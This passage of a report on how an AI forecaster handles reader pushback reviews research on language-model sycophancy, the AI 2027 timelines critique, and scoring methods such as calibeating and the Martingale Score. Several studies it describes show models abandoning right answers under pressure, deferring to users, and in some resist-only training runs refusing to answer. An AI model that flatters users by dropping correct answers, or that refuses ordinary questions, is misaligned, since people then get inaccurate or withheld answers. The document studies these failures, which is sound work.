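In *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) showed that training a model to keep its answer under pressure, the obvious remedy for sycophancy, can go wrong. They had two small models debate trivia questions and generated several possible replies at each turn, some resistant and some accommodating. They scored each reply by how many correct answers it contained or led to later in the debate, then trained models to prefer the higher-scoring replies. One version learned only from examples of resisting wrong answers, one only from examples of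 accepting right ones, and one from an equal mix.

The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 70B, the largest model they trained.

| Training | Kept a right answer when challenged | Accepted a right correction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 62% |
| Accepting only | 42% | 66% |
| Resisting only | 51% | 14% |
| Both | 80% | 69% |

Training the model only to resist pushback almost eliminated its ability to accept corrections. It also didn't make the model better at keeping right answers, partly because some training runs produced a model that refused to answer. Training the model both to resist and to accept pushback improved both abilities. Before training, asking "Are you sure?" cut the model's accuracy on trivia from 73% to 40%. After this balanced training, the question had almost no effect on accuracy.

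The researchers then found that the balanced training had taught a smaller model to choose the answer it rated more plausible. They could predict with 96% accuracy whether it would switch, using only the probabilities it gave to its own answer and to the alternative. This works for trivia, where a model can often recognise a right answer that it failed to produce. It would help less with a forecast, because the model can't have learned the outcome.

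Newer research also casts doubt on how reliably balanced training works. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested four small open models on four sets of questions. After their first answer, the models received either pressure without evidence or a note supporting the correct answer. Before training, they gave up right answers under pressure in 17 to 74% of cases on average, and used the notes to correct wrong answers in 54 to 64%.

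Training one of the models, Llama 3.1 8B, to resist pressure on a fact-checking task reduced its yielding by 33 points, but also lowered its use of good evidence by 49 to 54 points. Training both skills together helped, but in 7 of the 16 combinations of model and question set it did not improve both. Qwen3-8B, which rarely yielded before training, yielded more often on all four question sets after it was trained to resist.

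The models also used a note less often when the researchers presented it as the user's own claim. Averaged over the question sets, the correction rate fell by 7 to 15 points, although the content was the same. The forecaster could similarly discount a reader's accurate account of the committee vote, which is another reason for it to find the original report.

Resisting pressure and accepting evidence may be hard to separate because they rely on some of the same parts of a model. In two small models, Shapira and colleagues identified the 1,000 numerical weights, out of billions, that contributed most to sycophancy, and set them to zero. The models became less sycophantic and did about as well as before on unrelated tasks, but they also accepted fewer corrections from credible sources. About a third of these weights were also among the 1,000 that the researchers linked to deference to reliable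 sources. Ma and colleagues also found substantial overlap, and their attempt to adjust one behaviour without the other brought only modest gains, and not for every model.

Atwell and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 1B to be consistent with Bayes' rule rather than to resist pushback. In one method, they fine-tuned it on 600 of its own probability estimates that came closest to the rule. In the other, they trained it to prefer the more consistent of two estimates. Neither method requires known outcomes, and both reduced the model's departures from the rule.

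The effect on sycophancy was mixed. With direct questions, the first method cut the extra effect of a user's opinion from 1.16 log odds to 0.12, but it raised the effect of a third person's opinion from almost nothing to 0.66. The model now deferred to other people almost as much as to users. When the researchers averaged several answers instead, the first method raised the total effect of a user's opinion from 0.51 to 0.77. The second method reduced the total effect under both ways of asking, but the researchers tested it only on this one very small model.

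### Correcting the numbers afterwards

An operator can also adjust a model's output without changing the model. Atwell and colleagues first calibrate the probabilities a model gives before seeing the evidence by comparing them with known outcomes. This calibration changes the odds by some factor, and they multiply the odds the model gives after seeing the evidence by the same factor.

Suppose a model moves from 40% to 60% after some news, but events it rates at 40% happen 30% of the time. Correcting the starting forecast to 30% multiplies its odds by 0.64, and applying the same factor to the odds of the 60% forecast lowers it to 49%. The implied likelihood ratio of the news remains 2.25, so the correction preserves the weight the model gave the news. If the operator corrected only the starting forecast, the model would appear to have moved from 30% to 60%, which implies a ratio of 3.5. In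 the experiments, correcting only the starting probabilities increased the departures from Bayes' rule, while correcting both reduced them.

This repairs a bad starting point, but the user's opinion still affects the later estimate. Sicilia and colleagues address that effect more directly with a method that estimates how likely a model's answer is to be correct, taking into account whether a user made a suggestion and how confident the user claimed to be. On factual questions where 75% of the suggestions were right, it explained 7.3% of the variation in correctness, compared with 2.6% for the standard method. Both figures are low, but the comparison suggests that operators gain something by recording these details about user suggestions.

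### Prompts and fresh contexts

The easiest remedy is an instruction not to be sycophantic. Shapira and colleagues tested such instructions that mentioned only users. The models adopted fewer suggestions from users, but also fewer from credible sources, and the two reductions correlated at 0.87 across the leading models. An operator who tells a forecaster "don't give in to users" should check that the forecaster still responds to a genuine committee report.

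Changing how the disagreement is presented to the model works better. *Challenging the Evaluator* (Kim and Khashabi, 2025) collected questions on which two language models gave different answers. In one condition, the first model received the second model's answer and reasoning as a follow-up message from a user. In another, it saw both answers at once and had to choose the more accurate one.

Seven of the eight models adopted the opposing answer more often when it came as a follow-up than when they judged the two answers side by side. Llama 4 Scout adopted it in 78% of follow-up cases and 53% of side-by-side cases, and GPT-4.1 did so in 36% and 27%. GPT-4o mini was the exception, with 38% and 46%.

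The wording of a challenge mattered even more than the reasons in it. When a message formally asked the models to assess another answer but gave no reasoning, they adopted that answer in 24% of cases on average. They adopted it in 56% of cases when the message gave full reasoning, and in 85% when it simply asserted the other answer, as in "The answer should be C". All these messages proposed the same answer, so a reader who bluntly asserts an answer could move a forecaster further than one who carefully explains the reasoning for it.

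Kim and Khashabi also subtracted how often the models abandoned a right answer from how often they corrected a wrong one. The difference was 25 percentage points for side-by-side judging, 21 for a follow-up with full reasoning and 17 for the blunt assertion. The models' initial accuracy was about 50%, so side-by-side judging would raise it to about 62% and the blunt assertion to about 59%. These two results are fairly close because the models also accepted the blunt assertion in most cases where it was right. In a thread where most objections are wrong, the same readiness to agree would do much more damage.

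The researchers recommend starting a new session and presenting the disagreement as an evaluation. For the bill, the operator could give a fresh instance two short analyses, one starting from a base rate of 20% and the other from 40%, and ask which is better supported. The prompt wouldn't reveal which analysis was the forecaster's and which was a reader's. This should also remove the boost that Kumaran and colleagues found when a model recognised an answer as its own. The operator should then swap the analyses and repeat the comparison, in case their order affects the choice.

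### Dividing the work

These results suggest giving different parts of a revision to separate instances of a model:

1. A checking instance reads the replies and extracts their facts and arguments. It opens the original sources, compares disputed steps side by side, and passes on what it has confirmed without any verdicts, probabilities or names.
2. A forecasting instance receives the question, the stored list of evidence and the confirmed additions. It sees neither the replies nor the published forecast. The operator runs it several times and averages the results.
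3. A fixed formula adds the opinion of the blind sample, with a weight based on past scores and a cap on the total movement.

For the bill, the checking instance would pass on the committee report once and reject the two mistaken arguments about the base rate and the budget. If the forecasting instance then estimated 46%, the formula would raise the forecast to 48%. The forecasting instance would never see the 350 demands for a higher number, so it would give the same answer if they had all been for a lower one.

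The operator has to hide both the demands and the published forecast from the forecaster. In Kumaran and colleagues' experiment, the model that saw opposing advice but not its own first answer was 30 points less confident than it should have been. Hiding only the published forecast could therefore make the forecaster easier to sway than hiding nothing.

This division of labour is an inference from separate experiments, most of them on factual questions. None tested the whole arrangement on forecasts under public pressure, and it has several weak points.

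The checking instance still reads persuasive text, and it may accept a forged document or dismiss a true claim because a user made it. When it removes a reader's verdict from a reply, it may also remove an argument, since a sentence like "you have underestimated the coalition's discipline" contains some of each. A person could compare a sample of its summaries with the original replies.

Separate instances of one model are also not independent. If the model misunderstands parliamentary procedure, the checking instance may approve the forecasting instance's mistake. In Schneider and Schramm's study, three copies of one model gained nothing from reading one another's forecasts. The copies of Gemini showed the largest losses, but the samples were too small to establish a difference between models. Checking with another developer's model would help, but models trained on similar text may still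 share some errors.

A forecasting instance that searches the web may find the published forecast or the comment thread, so the operator has to block those pages. Forecasting from scratch each time also adds noise, as it did for the model without memory in Tao and colleagues' study. The operator should therefore check the new forecast against the old odds after updating them for the new evidence.

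The formula also adjusts slowly when a crowd becomes better informed, because the weight comes from past scores.

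## When to publish a revision and how to explain it

The forecaster's estimate for the bill is now 48%, but the displayed number is still 30%. The forecaster should revise its estimate as soon as it learns something. The operator can choose when to update the display, and has reasons to do so quickly as well as reasons to wait.

### When to change the number on display

Leaving the published forecast at 30% when the estimate is 48% worsens the expected Brier score by 0.18², or about 0.032. If the published forecast were 46%, the expected score would worsen by only 0.0004.

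The operator could update the display immediately, at fixed times, or only when the estimate has moved past a threshold. Immediate updates publish the random variation between runs, which readers may mistake for news. Fixed times are easy to follow, but if the display changes only on Mondays, it stays wrong for six days after a Tuesday committee vote. A threshold of 3 points hides most of the noise and worsens the expected Brier score by at most 0.0009.

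The policy also affects how much critics can gain by complaining. Suppose the displayed number is right, but each new run has a random error of about 1.5 points. A run then comes out at least 3 points too high about 2% of the time. If the forecaster ran again after every complaint and published any change past the 3-point threshold, 30 complaints would give critics an even chance of getting a higher number without supplying any evidence. The forecaster should therefore run again only when there is new evidence or a scheduled update is due, however many people complain.

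A reasonable compromise is to publish at once when confirmed evidence moves the estimate past the threshold, and to hold changes in opinion until a fixed date. Each time the operator publishes, it should give the whole current estimate. The 2 points from the blind sample wouldn't justify a revision on their own, but the operator should include them in the revision that the committee report makes necessary.

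The operator should apply the threshold to the difference between the latest estimate and the displayed number. If it compared each estimate with the previous day's, the forecast could rise by a point a day for weeks without triggering a revision. Near 0% or 100%, the operator also needs a threshold in log odds, because a rise from 2% to 4% is only 2 points but doubles the probability.

### Why accurate forecasters make small revisions

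In *Small steps to accuracy* (2020), Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues studied a forecasting tournament that ran from 2011 to 2015 and collected over 400,000 forecasts on almost 500 geopolitical questions. Their main analysis covered 515 people who worked alone and had revised their forecasts on at least ten questions. The researchers measured each person's habits on half of the questions and their accuracy on the other half.

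Forecasters who revised more often than most, and by smaller amounts, were the most accurate. Their average Brier score was 0.292, compared with 0.432 for those who made rare, large revisions. (These scores run from 0 to 2, while this report usually uses a scale from 0 to 1.) The average participant made two forecasts per question and moved 20 points at a time, while superforecasters made about five and moved 11 points.

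People who made small revisions had more accurate first forecasts, so they had less to correct. People who made frequent revisions started out no more accurate than anyone else but finished more accurate, and they followed more news links. An hour of training, which covered base rates among other things, made revisions 12% smaller, though it didn't tell people to make small ones.

A forecaster can't become more accurate just by making smaller revisions. When Atanasov and colleagues recalculated the forecasts as if every revision had been 30% smaller, the final Brier scores became up to 4% worse. Revisions 20 to 30% larger would have improved them by about 0.3%. This suggests that forecasters under-reacted slightly, although a separate measure of volatility suggested that most people's forecasts moved too much.

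The researchers also warn that their results may not apply where single events often cause large shifts, as in sport or drug trials. Single events can also sharply change a bill's chances. If the forecaster responded to the committee report by moving from 30% to 46% in four weekly steps, its expected Brier score would average 0.0056 worse over those weeks than if it had moved at once. After the first step, anyone who knew the policy could predict the next three, which breaks the martingale property. If the head of state signed the bill, the forecast should rise to almost 100% the same day.

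An operator might also be tempted to move a forecast by a point or two to show critics that it has listened. Atanasov and colleagues discuss earlier research by Fildes and others, in which experts' small adjustments to statistical forecasts made the forecasts worse and larger adjustments improved them. They suggest the small adjustments may have served mainly to signal competence. The 2-point change to the bill forecast is justified only because it comes from a weight based on past scores.

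### What a revision notice should contain

A notice should let readers see what caused the change and check it. For the bill, the operator could publish this:

> The forecast that the bill will become law by 30 June has risen from 30% to 48%. The committee's approval of the bill, in a report that a reader sent us, accounts for 16 points. Among comparable bills, 80% of those that became law had committee approval by this stage, compared with 40% of those that failed. Readers' opinions account for the other 2 points. A random sample of 200 readers who had not seen the forecast gave a median of 60%, but similar samples have been less accurate than the forecaster, so this one has a weight of 14%. Two arguments did not change the forecast. Some readers proposed a base rate of 40%, but that figure covers a full two-year session, and the rate for bills with this little time left is 20%. Others expected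 supporters to attach the bill to the budget, which the legislature's rules forbid. If the leadership schedules a final vote by 1 June, the forecast will rise to about 62%. If it does not, the forecast will fall to about 16%.

The last paragraph assumes that leaders schedule a vote by then for 90% of bills that become law and 50% of those that fail. That makes the chance of a scheduled vote 69%, and the weighted average of the two forecasts, 62% with a scheduled vote and 16% without one, is 48%. Publishing both forecasts in advance makes it harder for the forecaster to welcome good news and later explain away bad news.

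The revision notice includes thanks to a reader for evidence but leaves out the 350 demands for a higher number, because mentioning them would suggest that the number of demands matters. The operator should write the notice from the stored calculation, since a language model's account of the change may not match that calculation.

### Explaining why a forecast has not changed

Suppose another 500 people then ask for 80%, and some of them argue that the prime minister's support guarantees success. The operator could publish a matching notice:

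> The forecast remains at 48% after a review on 25 May. Replies since the last revision contain one new argument, that the prime minister's support makes the bill certain to pass. The forecast already reflects that support, and several comparable bills failed despite having it. A search found no other news that would change the estimate. Many readers think the number should be higher, but the forecast already includes the opinions of a random sample, and the next sample is due on 3 June. The leadership's decision on a final vote, expected by 1 June, is still the event most likely to change the forecast.

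The date matters because, without it, readers can't tell whether anyone has reviewed an unchanged forecast. In Atanasov and colleagues' data, people who often re-entered the same forecast were slightly less accurate. The association is weak, but it is a reason not to assume that leaving a forecast unchanged is the safe choice.

A forecast with a deadline can also need revising when nothing happens. If the bill were equally likely to pass in each remaining week, given that it hadn't passed already, a 48% chance would fall to 28% by the halfway point. Keeping the published forecast at 48% until then would only make sense if other evidence had made passage more likely.

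### Changing the firmness and leaving the probability alone

Some objections show that a forecast is less firm than it looked without showing that it is too high or too low. Suppose a reader finds that the figures of 80% and 40% for committee approval come from only 20 past bills. The forecaster's best estimate of the likelihood ratio is still 2, so the probability doesn't change. But ratios from 1.3 to 3 are now plausible, which would put the forecast, before the adjustment for opinion, between 36% and 56%. The operator should add that range to the notice.

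Disagreement in both directions can make a forecast less firm. If half of the readers with good records say 20% and the other half say 75%, their opinions may roughly cancel out, but some of them probably know something the forecaster doesn't. Criticism can also make a forecast firmer if capable people look hard for a mistake and don't find one.

Readers can understand how firm a forecast is more easily from a range of future forecasts than from a label such as "medium confidence". The 62% and 16% in the revision notice already show that the 48% forecast for the bill is not firm.

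### The critique of the AI 2027 timelines model

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, has left a detailed record of which objections changed its numbers. In April 2025 it published the scenario *AI 2027* with a supporting model. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) describes the model, which estimated when a leading company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI that could do any coding task the company's best engineer could, but much faster and more cheaply. One version extended METR's trend in the length of tasks that AI systems can complete. Its median was 2027, while Lifland's overall median, which also allowed for factors outside the model, was 2030.

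In *50*, an episode of the podcast AXRP, Lifland told Filan (2026) that 2027 had been close to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimate when the team started writing the scenario, but that his median had moved later by publication. Moving the story by a year or two would have taken a lot of work, and the team kept the 2027 date, which they still considered one of the most likely.

In June 2025 a computational physicist writing as titotal published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. It criticized, among other things, a "superexponential" curve to which Lifland had given a 45% probability. On this curve, each doubling of task length takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, infinitely many take 4.5/(1 − 0.9) = 45 months. The curve therefore reaches infinitely long tasks in under four years, whether AI can now handle 15-minute tasks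 or only nanosecond ones.

titotal also ran the model backwards and found that it made AI progress 66% faster than in 2022 because of help from AI itself. Jurkovic's own estimate of the speed-up in algorithmic progress was 3 to 30%. The cause was a bug. The code should have interpolated the extra speed that AI gives researchers (the multiplier minus 1), but it interpolated the whole multiplier. Halfway between multipliers of 1.1 and 8.5, it gave 3.06 instead of 1.87.

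The AI Futures Project paid titotal $500 and replied at length in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*. The table shows what happened to the main objections.

| Objection | Response | Direct effect on the model's median |
|---|---|---|
| The speed-up from AI assistance is too large | Fixed the bug | About 9 months later |
| The superexponential curve has little support | Withdrew one argument and defended the curve with others | None |
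| A widely shared graph didn't come from the model | Agreed and promised a correction | None |
| The simulation didn't use a benchmark trend shown in the write-up | Agreed to clarify the text | None |
| Very different curves fit the same data | Agreed | None |
| People shouldn't base life decisions on the model | Disagreed, arguing that a flawed model is better than intuition alone | None |

Corrections from titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, and a few of the team's own, moved the median date for a superhuman coder under Lifland's assumptions from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of one by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. Lifland had first replied that the critique wouldn't significantly change the team's overall median, then added a note that it might. It is safer to recalculate before saying how much an objection changes the forecast.

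The team concluded that it had given superexponential growth too little weight. Task length is measured by how long people need, so an AI that was better than people at tasks of every length would have an unlimited task length. This is a fair argument that growth must eventually speed up, but it doesn't establish the 10% figure or show that the change has begun. titotal drew two curves that fitted the past about equally well, but by 2030 one reached infinity and the other only a few months. This was a good reason to state the forecast less confidently, though it didn't show which way to move the median. In his updated model, Lifland treated the 10% as uncertain.

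The press then misread the revisions. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that several newspapers compared the old most likely year with a different statistic produced by a new model. When a forecast has a long tail of late dates, the most likely year comes before the median, so part of the apparent delay came from the comparison. Reporters also mistook the website's default forecast, which used Lifland's assumptions, for Kokotajlo's, and the team changed the default. A revision notice should compare the same quantity before and after, and state whose estimate it is.

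New evidence later led Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) to forecast earlier dates for a similar milestone, an AI that a company would rather keep than its human software engineers. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The update listed the reasons, including newly tested models and a faster trend in METR's data. The forecasters also gave a little weight to the views of researchers at AI companies who expected automated AI research even sooner. Fixing the bug was still right, because the bug had made the model's dates earlier than its own assumptions implied.

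*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reports that by August the medians had hardly moved, but the team felt "somewhat more confident". One of Kokotajlo's reasons was that extrapolating task length, the speed-up of programmers and company revenue gave similar dates. The three methods share a model and one person's guesses, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between three independent methods. More confidence in a forecast of a date also narrows the range, which changes the probability of particular years even if the median stays the same.

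The AI Futures Project had tentatively planned quarterly updates, but the update after April's came out in mid-August, and its blog listed no further timelines update by early October. An automated forecaster should be able to keep to a schedule more easily.

### Forecasts that change what happens

Some readers complained that a published 30% would make wavering legislators give up on the bill. If so, the forecaster should estimate the effect. Suppose the bill has a 48% chance when the display shows 50%, and every 10 points less on the display lowers that chance by 1 point. Publishing 30% would then reduce it to 46%. The forecaster needs a number *q* that is still right after people have read it:

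*q* = 0.48 + 0.1(*q* − 0.5)

The solution is 47.8%, so even a justified complaint of this kind would hardly change the forecast.

Publishing a warning can make the predicted event less likely. Suppose a city has a 60% chance of a water shortage if nobody expects one, and the chance falls by 4 points for every 10 points in the published forecast because residents save water. Publishing 60% would reduce the real chance to 36%. A forecast of 43% would remain accurate after publication, but it would hide the risk if residents did nothing. The operator could publish two forecasts, one for normal water use and one for reduced use, and score only the one whose condition comes true. Lifland and colleagues made a similar choice in August 2026, when they specified that their dates assume AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so their forecast wouldn't be wrong if a government read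 it and slowed development.

In extreme cases, more than one forecast would be accurate if published. Suppose depositors will empty a weak bank if they see a published chance of failure above 50%, and will otherwise leave their money alone. The bank might then have a 90% chance of failing if the forecaster publishes 90%, and a 5% chance if the forecaster publishes 5%. Evidence about the bank can't settle which to publish, so the operator can reasonably choose the less harmful number or publish nothing.

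Most complaints about harm don't involve the forecast affecting the event. A reader may accept that 48% is accurate but object that it discourages the bill's supporters or that it appeared on the morning of a vote. The operator can respond by adding that the bill still has almost an even chance, or by pausing updates while legislators vote. It should set any pause in advance, apply it to both rises and falls, and store the unpublished estimates to score later. Publishing 60% instead to encourage supporters would worsen the expected Brier score by 0.014, and readers would no longer know which other forecasts the operator had adjusted for their benefit.

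## Testing whether the revisions improve the forecasts

The bill's outcome, which will be known on 30 June, won't settle whether the operator was right to replace 30% with 48%. If the bill passes, the old forecast gets a Brier score of 0.49 and the new one 0.27. If it fails, the old forecast gets 0.09 and the new one 0.23. When the odds are almost even, which forecast scores better depends mostly on luck. The operator can learn more by comparing old and revised forecasts over many questions, and by using tests that don't need outcomes.

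### Scoring forecasts before and after pushback

For every question, the operator should store one forecast made before any pushback, one updated only on confirmed evidence, and one updated on readers' opinions as well.

| Stored forecast for the bill | Score if it passes | Score if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Before pushback: 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| With evidence: 46% | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| With evidence and opinion: 48% | 0.27 | 0.23 |

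Suppose the right probability is 46%. Revising from 30% to 48% then improves the expected score by 0.16² − 0.02², or about 0.025. On any single question, however, the revision either gains 0.22 or loses 0.14, so the standard deviation is 0.18. The standard error of the average gain is 0.18 divided by the square root of the number of questions. With about 200 similar, independent questions, the expected gain is twice the standard error, but the measured gain has only an even chance of being at least twice the standard error. With about 400 questions, that chance rises to 80%.

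Small revisions are much harder to test. For a fully justified change near 50%, the number of questions needed is about 4 divided by the square of the change, written as a decimal. Testing revisions the size of the 2 points (0.02) that the blind sample added to the bill's forecast would therefore take about 10,000 questions. The operator can more easily check the 14% weight that produced those 2 points, because estimating it uses the whole gap between the forecaster's 46% and the readers' 60%.

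Researchers also have trouble telling whether a change improves an agent's forecasts. When Murphy removed the structured summary of evidence in one comparison, the agent's Brier score worsened by 0.0057. Resampling the questions gave a 95% interval from an improvement of 0.012 to a deterioration of 0.029, so the summary may have helped a little or not at all.

Further research can also make a later forecast more accurate. Chai and colleagues recorded their agents' probabilities at successive stages of research, without any public pushback. On 229 ForecastBench questions, one model's average Brier score improved from 0.200 at the first stage to 0.160 at the last, with little change over the final quarter of the process. This 0.04 gain is larger than the 0.025 expected from revising the bill's forecast.

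The operator therefore needs a fourth forecast, made at the same time as the revised one by a copy of the system that can read the same news but none of the replies. If the copy finds the committee vote by itself and also arrives at 46%, the readers' links added nothing to the forecast.

### Separating calibration from discrimination

Revisions can improve a Brier score by correcting a general bias or by telling likely events from unlikely ones. Foster and Hart (2023), in *Calibeating*, separate the two by grouping all the occasions on which a forecaster gave the same number. The calibration score is the average squared gap between that number and how often the events in the group happened. The refinement score is the average variance of the outcomes within the groups. It is low when the forecaster discriminates well, so that nearly everything in one group happens and nearly nothing in another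 does. The two scores add up to the Brier score:

Brier score = calibration score + refinement score

In their example, it rains every other day. One forecaster says 100% before each wet day and 0% before each dry one, while another says 50% every day. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the first has a Brier score of 0 and the second 0.25. A third forecaster who says 75% before wet days and 25% before dry ones is badly calibrated, with a calibration score of 0.0625, but discriminates perfectly. Anyone who noticed the pattern could make those forecasts perfect by changing 75% to 100% and 25% to 0%.

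Foster and Vohra proved in 1998 that a forecaster can guarantee calibration in the long run, whatever the outcomes are. Their method chooses forecasts partly at random, using only past forecasts and outcomes, so it requires no knowledge of the subject being forecast. Because a good calibration score therefore doesn't prove expertise, Foster and Hart recommend judging experts by the Brier score.

Foster and Hart also show how to gain calibration without losing expertise, which they call "calibeating". Whenever the forecaster is about to give a number, the operator replaces it with the share of events that happened the previous times the forecaster gave that number. If bills given 30% have so far passed 40% of the time, the next 30% becomes 40%. They prove that in the long run this lowers the Brier score by at least the original calibration score, for any sequence of outcomes.

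Such a correction matters when critics nearly always push in the same direction. Suppose a forecaster gave 30% to 200 bills, of which 80 became law. The forecaster's calibration score is 0.01 and its refinement score 0.24, for a Brier score of 0.25. If readers had complained that every forecast was too low and the forecaster had raised them all to 40%, its Brier score would have improved to 0.24. But the readers wouldn't have helped it judge which bills were more likely to pass, and it could have made the same correction using its own past record.

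Now suppose readers sent evidence about individual bills, and the forecaster raised 100 of the forecasts to 50% and cut the other 100 to 20%. If 60 bills in the first group and 20 in the second became law, the calibration score would be 0.005 and the refinement score 0.20, for a Brier score of 0.205. These forecasts are slightly miscalibrated but much more useful than giving every bill 40%. The operator should calibeat the old forecasts before comparing them with the revised ones. Otherwise, readers could get credit for knowing about particular bills when they had only noticed a general bias.

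Both parts of the score are unreliable when the groups are small. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives 50% to ten events, chance alone produces an expected calibration score of 0.025, as large as the expected gain from revising the bill's forecast. Wider groups, such as all forecasts from 40 to 50%, reduce this error. The total Brier score doesn't depend on the grouping.

### Whether revisions are too large or too small

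A revision can improve the Brier score and still be the wrong size. The operator can check the size with a regression across many settled questions:

outcome − old forecast = *a* + *b* × (new forecast − old forecast)

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and *a* measures any bias that all the old forecasts share. If the slope *b* is 1, the revisions were the right size on average. A slope below 1 means the forecaster over-reacted, and a slope above 1 means it under-reacted. Suppose the forecaster raised many forecasts from 30% to 48%, and the old forecasts had no general bias. If 48% of those events happened, the slope would be 1. If only 39% happened, it would be 0.5, because half of the 18-point increase was unwarranted.

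When the operator leaves out *a*, the slope follows from the Brier scores by the same formula as the crowd's weight:

*b* = ½ + (old Brier score − new Brier score)/(2 × average squared revision)

Revisions therefore improve the score when the slope is above one half and worsen it when the slope is below. At a slope of 0.7, the forecaster over-reacts but still scores better than if it had never revised, and it would score best by making 70% of each change. If outcomes are as uncertain as the bill's, a slope estimated from 300 revisions of about 18 points has a standard error of 0.16, so the operator could barely distinguish 0.7 from 1.

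*Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning* (2026) applies a version of this regression to Qwen3-32B, an open language model, as it predicts the next value in a series of numbers. This version uses the error remaining after the revision, so its coefficient equals *b* − 1 and a negative value means over-reaction. The coefficient was negative at all six levels of persistence, which is how much of one value carries over to the next. The model over-reacted most when changes faded quickly, making the latest value a poor guide to the next. A passing wave of objections might similarly mislead a forecaster, but this experiment included no objections.

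A slope of 1 can result from two errors that cancel out, such as revising too little in response to documents and too much in response to demands. The operator should therefore estimate separate slopes for revisions based on evidence and revisions based on opinion. The regression also can't detect a forecaster that never revises, because there are no changes to measure. To find missed revisions, the operator can replace the new forecast in the formula with the number the critics wanted. If the slope is clearly above zero, the critics knew something that the forecaster failed to use.

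### Movement without learning

Some tests can be run before any question has resolved. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) compares how much a forecast moves with how much its uncertainty falls. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in the forecast probability *p*. Uncertainty is *p*(1 − *p*), which is largest at 50% and zero at 0 or 100%. For a forecaster who updates by Bayes' rule, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

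The original forecast for the bill illustrates this. Before the committee voted, it had a 52% chance of approving the bill. The forecaster expected to move to 46% if the committee approved it and to 12.5% otherwise. The squared change is 0.026 with approval and 0.031 without it, or 0.028 on average. Uncertainty starts at 0.21, then rises to 0.248 with approval or falls to 0.109 without it, so it also falls by 0.028 on average.

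The equality follows from the martingale property. If a forecast moves from *p* to *p*′, movement minus the fall in uncertainty is (2*p* − 1)(*p* − *p*′). This averages zero if *p*′ equals *p* on average. It is positive on average if forecasts tend to drift back toward 50%, as they might if the forecaster gave in to whoever objected last.

Suppose the bill's forecast had instead gone from 30% to 60%, 35%, 62% and then 40% as successive waves of readers objected. The movement is 0.09 + 0.0625 + 0.0729 + 0.0484 = 0.27. The forecaster appears to have changed its view four times and become less certain, with uncertainty rising by 0.03, from 0.21 to 0.24.

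One such path doesn't prove that a forecaster is irrational, because the equality holds only on average and a rational forecaster can also swing back and forth. In one of Augenblick and Rabin's examples, two politicians take turns, each time with a 25% chance of making a gaffe that loses them the election. The first politician's probability of winning is 43% before their own turn and 57% after surviving it. It can alternate between those values for weeks, until one of them makes a gaffe and it jumps to 0 or 100%.

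For a question that starts at 30%, the researchers' general bound implies that a single path is evidence against rational updating at the 5% level only if its total movement up to settlement exceeds about 2.5, which is about nine times the movement in the bill's path. The bound is cautious, and the researchers prefer to pool many forecasts and test whether the average difference is zero. As a rule of thumb, they require a combined movement of at least 3, or about 11 paths like the bill's.

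The researchers applied the test to forecasts of nearly 300 geopolitical events by more than 3,000 people. The forecasts moved 20% more than the fall in uncertainty justified. People whose forecasts moved a lot on one question also tended to move a lot on others, which suggests a stable habit. In a large sports betting market, movement and the fall in uncertainty were nearly equal once they had removed rapid price changes that looked like trading noise.

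Random error makes forecasts look too volatile. If each published forecast has an independent error with variance *σ*², the error adds 2*σ*² to the average movement per update. A typical error of 1.5 percentage points would add 0.045 over 100 daily updates. That is 21% of the 0.21 of movement expected from a forecast starting at 30%, about the same as the excess in the human forecasts.

*LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to remove this effect. A random error that pushes one forecast up makes the change before it larger and the change after it smaller. Consecutive changes therefore tend to have opposite signs, and the strength of that pattern gives an estimate of the noise to subtract. An AI forecaster's operator can also measure the noise directly by running the system repeatedly on the same evidence.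 If the noise reaches the published forecast, the operator should reduce it as well as allow for it in the test, because readers see it too.

The movement test can miss bad responses to pushback. A forecaster that ignores every reply can pass, because its forecasts may still be rational given the evidence it did use. A forecaster that jumps from 50% to 75% after every complaint also passes, because 2*p* − 1 is zero at 50%. A well-calibrated forecaster can also fail. Augenblick and Rabin imagine someone who forgets all earlier evidence and responds correctly to the latest item alone. Each forecast is calibrated, but the forecasts keep moving without the person becoming more certain. An AI forecaster that started again from the newest replies each day could behave the same way.

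### The Martingale Score

*Martingale Score*, published in December 2025, tests whether a model's starting probability predicts the direction in which it will move. The score is the slope *M* in this regression:

later probability − earlier probability = *c* + *M* × earlier probability

A rational forecaster should have a score of zero. A positive score means that high probabilities tend to rise relative to low ones, which indicates entrenchment. With a score of 0.1, a forecast of 80% would on average gain 6 percentage points relative to a forecast of 20%.

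The researchers tested six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, on forecasting questions from Metaculus and Polymarket, on debatable opinions from Reddit's r/ChangeMyView, and on whether an academic conference would accept a paper. Another model estimated the probability expressed at each step of the reasoning. When the models reasoned step by step, the score was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, prompt and subject. It averaged 0.037 per step for forecasts, 0.086 for papers and 0.103 for opinions. The effect can accumulate over a long chain of reasoning. When two copies of a model debated a forecasting question, none of the 18 scores differed significantly from zero.

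Set-ups with scores further from zero tended to have worse Brier scores on the forecasting questions. The researchers estimate that a set-up with a score of zero would do slightly better than always saying 50%, which gives a Brier score of 0.25, and that one with a score of 0.04 would do worse than always saying 50%. They adjusted for differences between models, prompts and reasoning methods, but other differences could still explain part of the link. They did not establish the same link for paper decisions, possibly because acceptance decisions are noisy.

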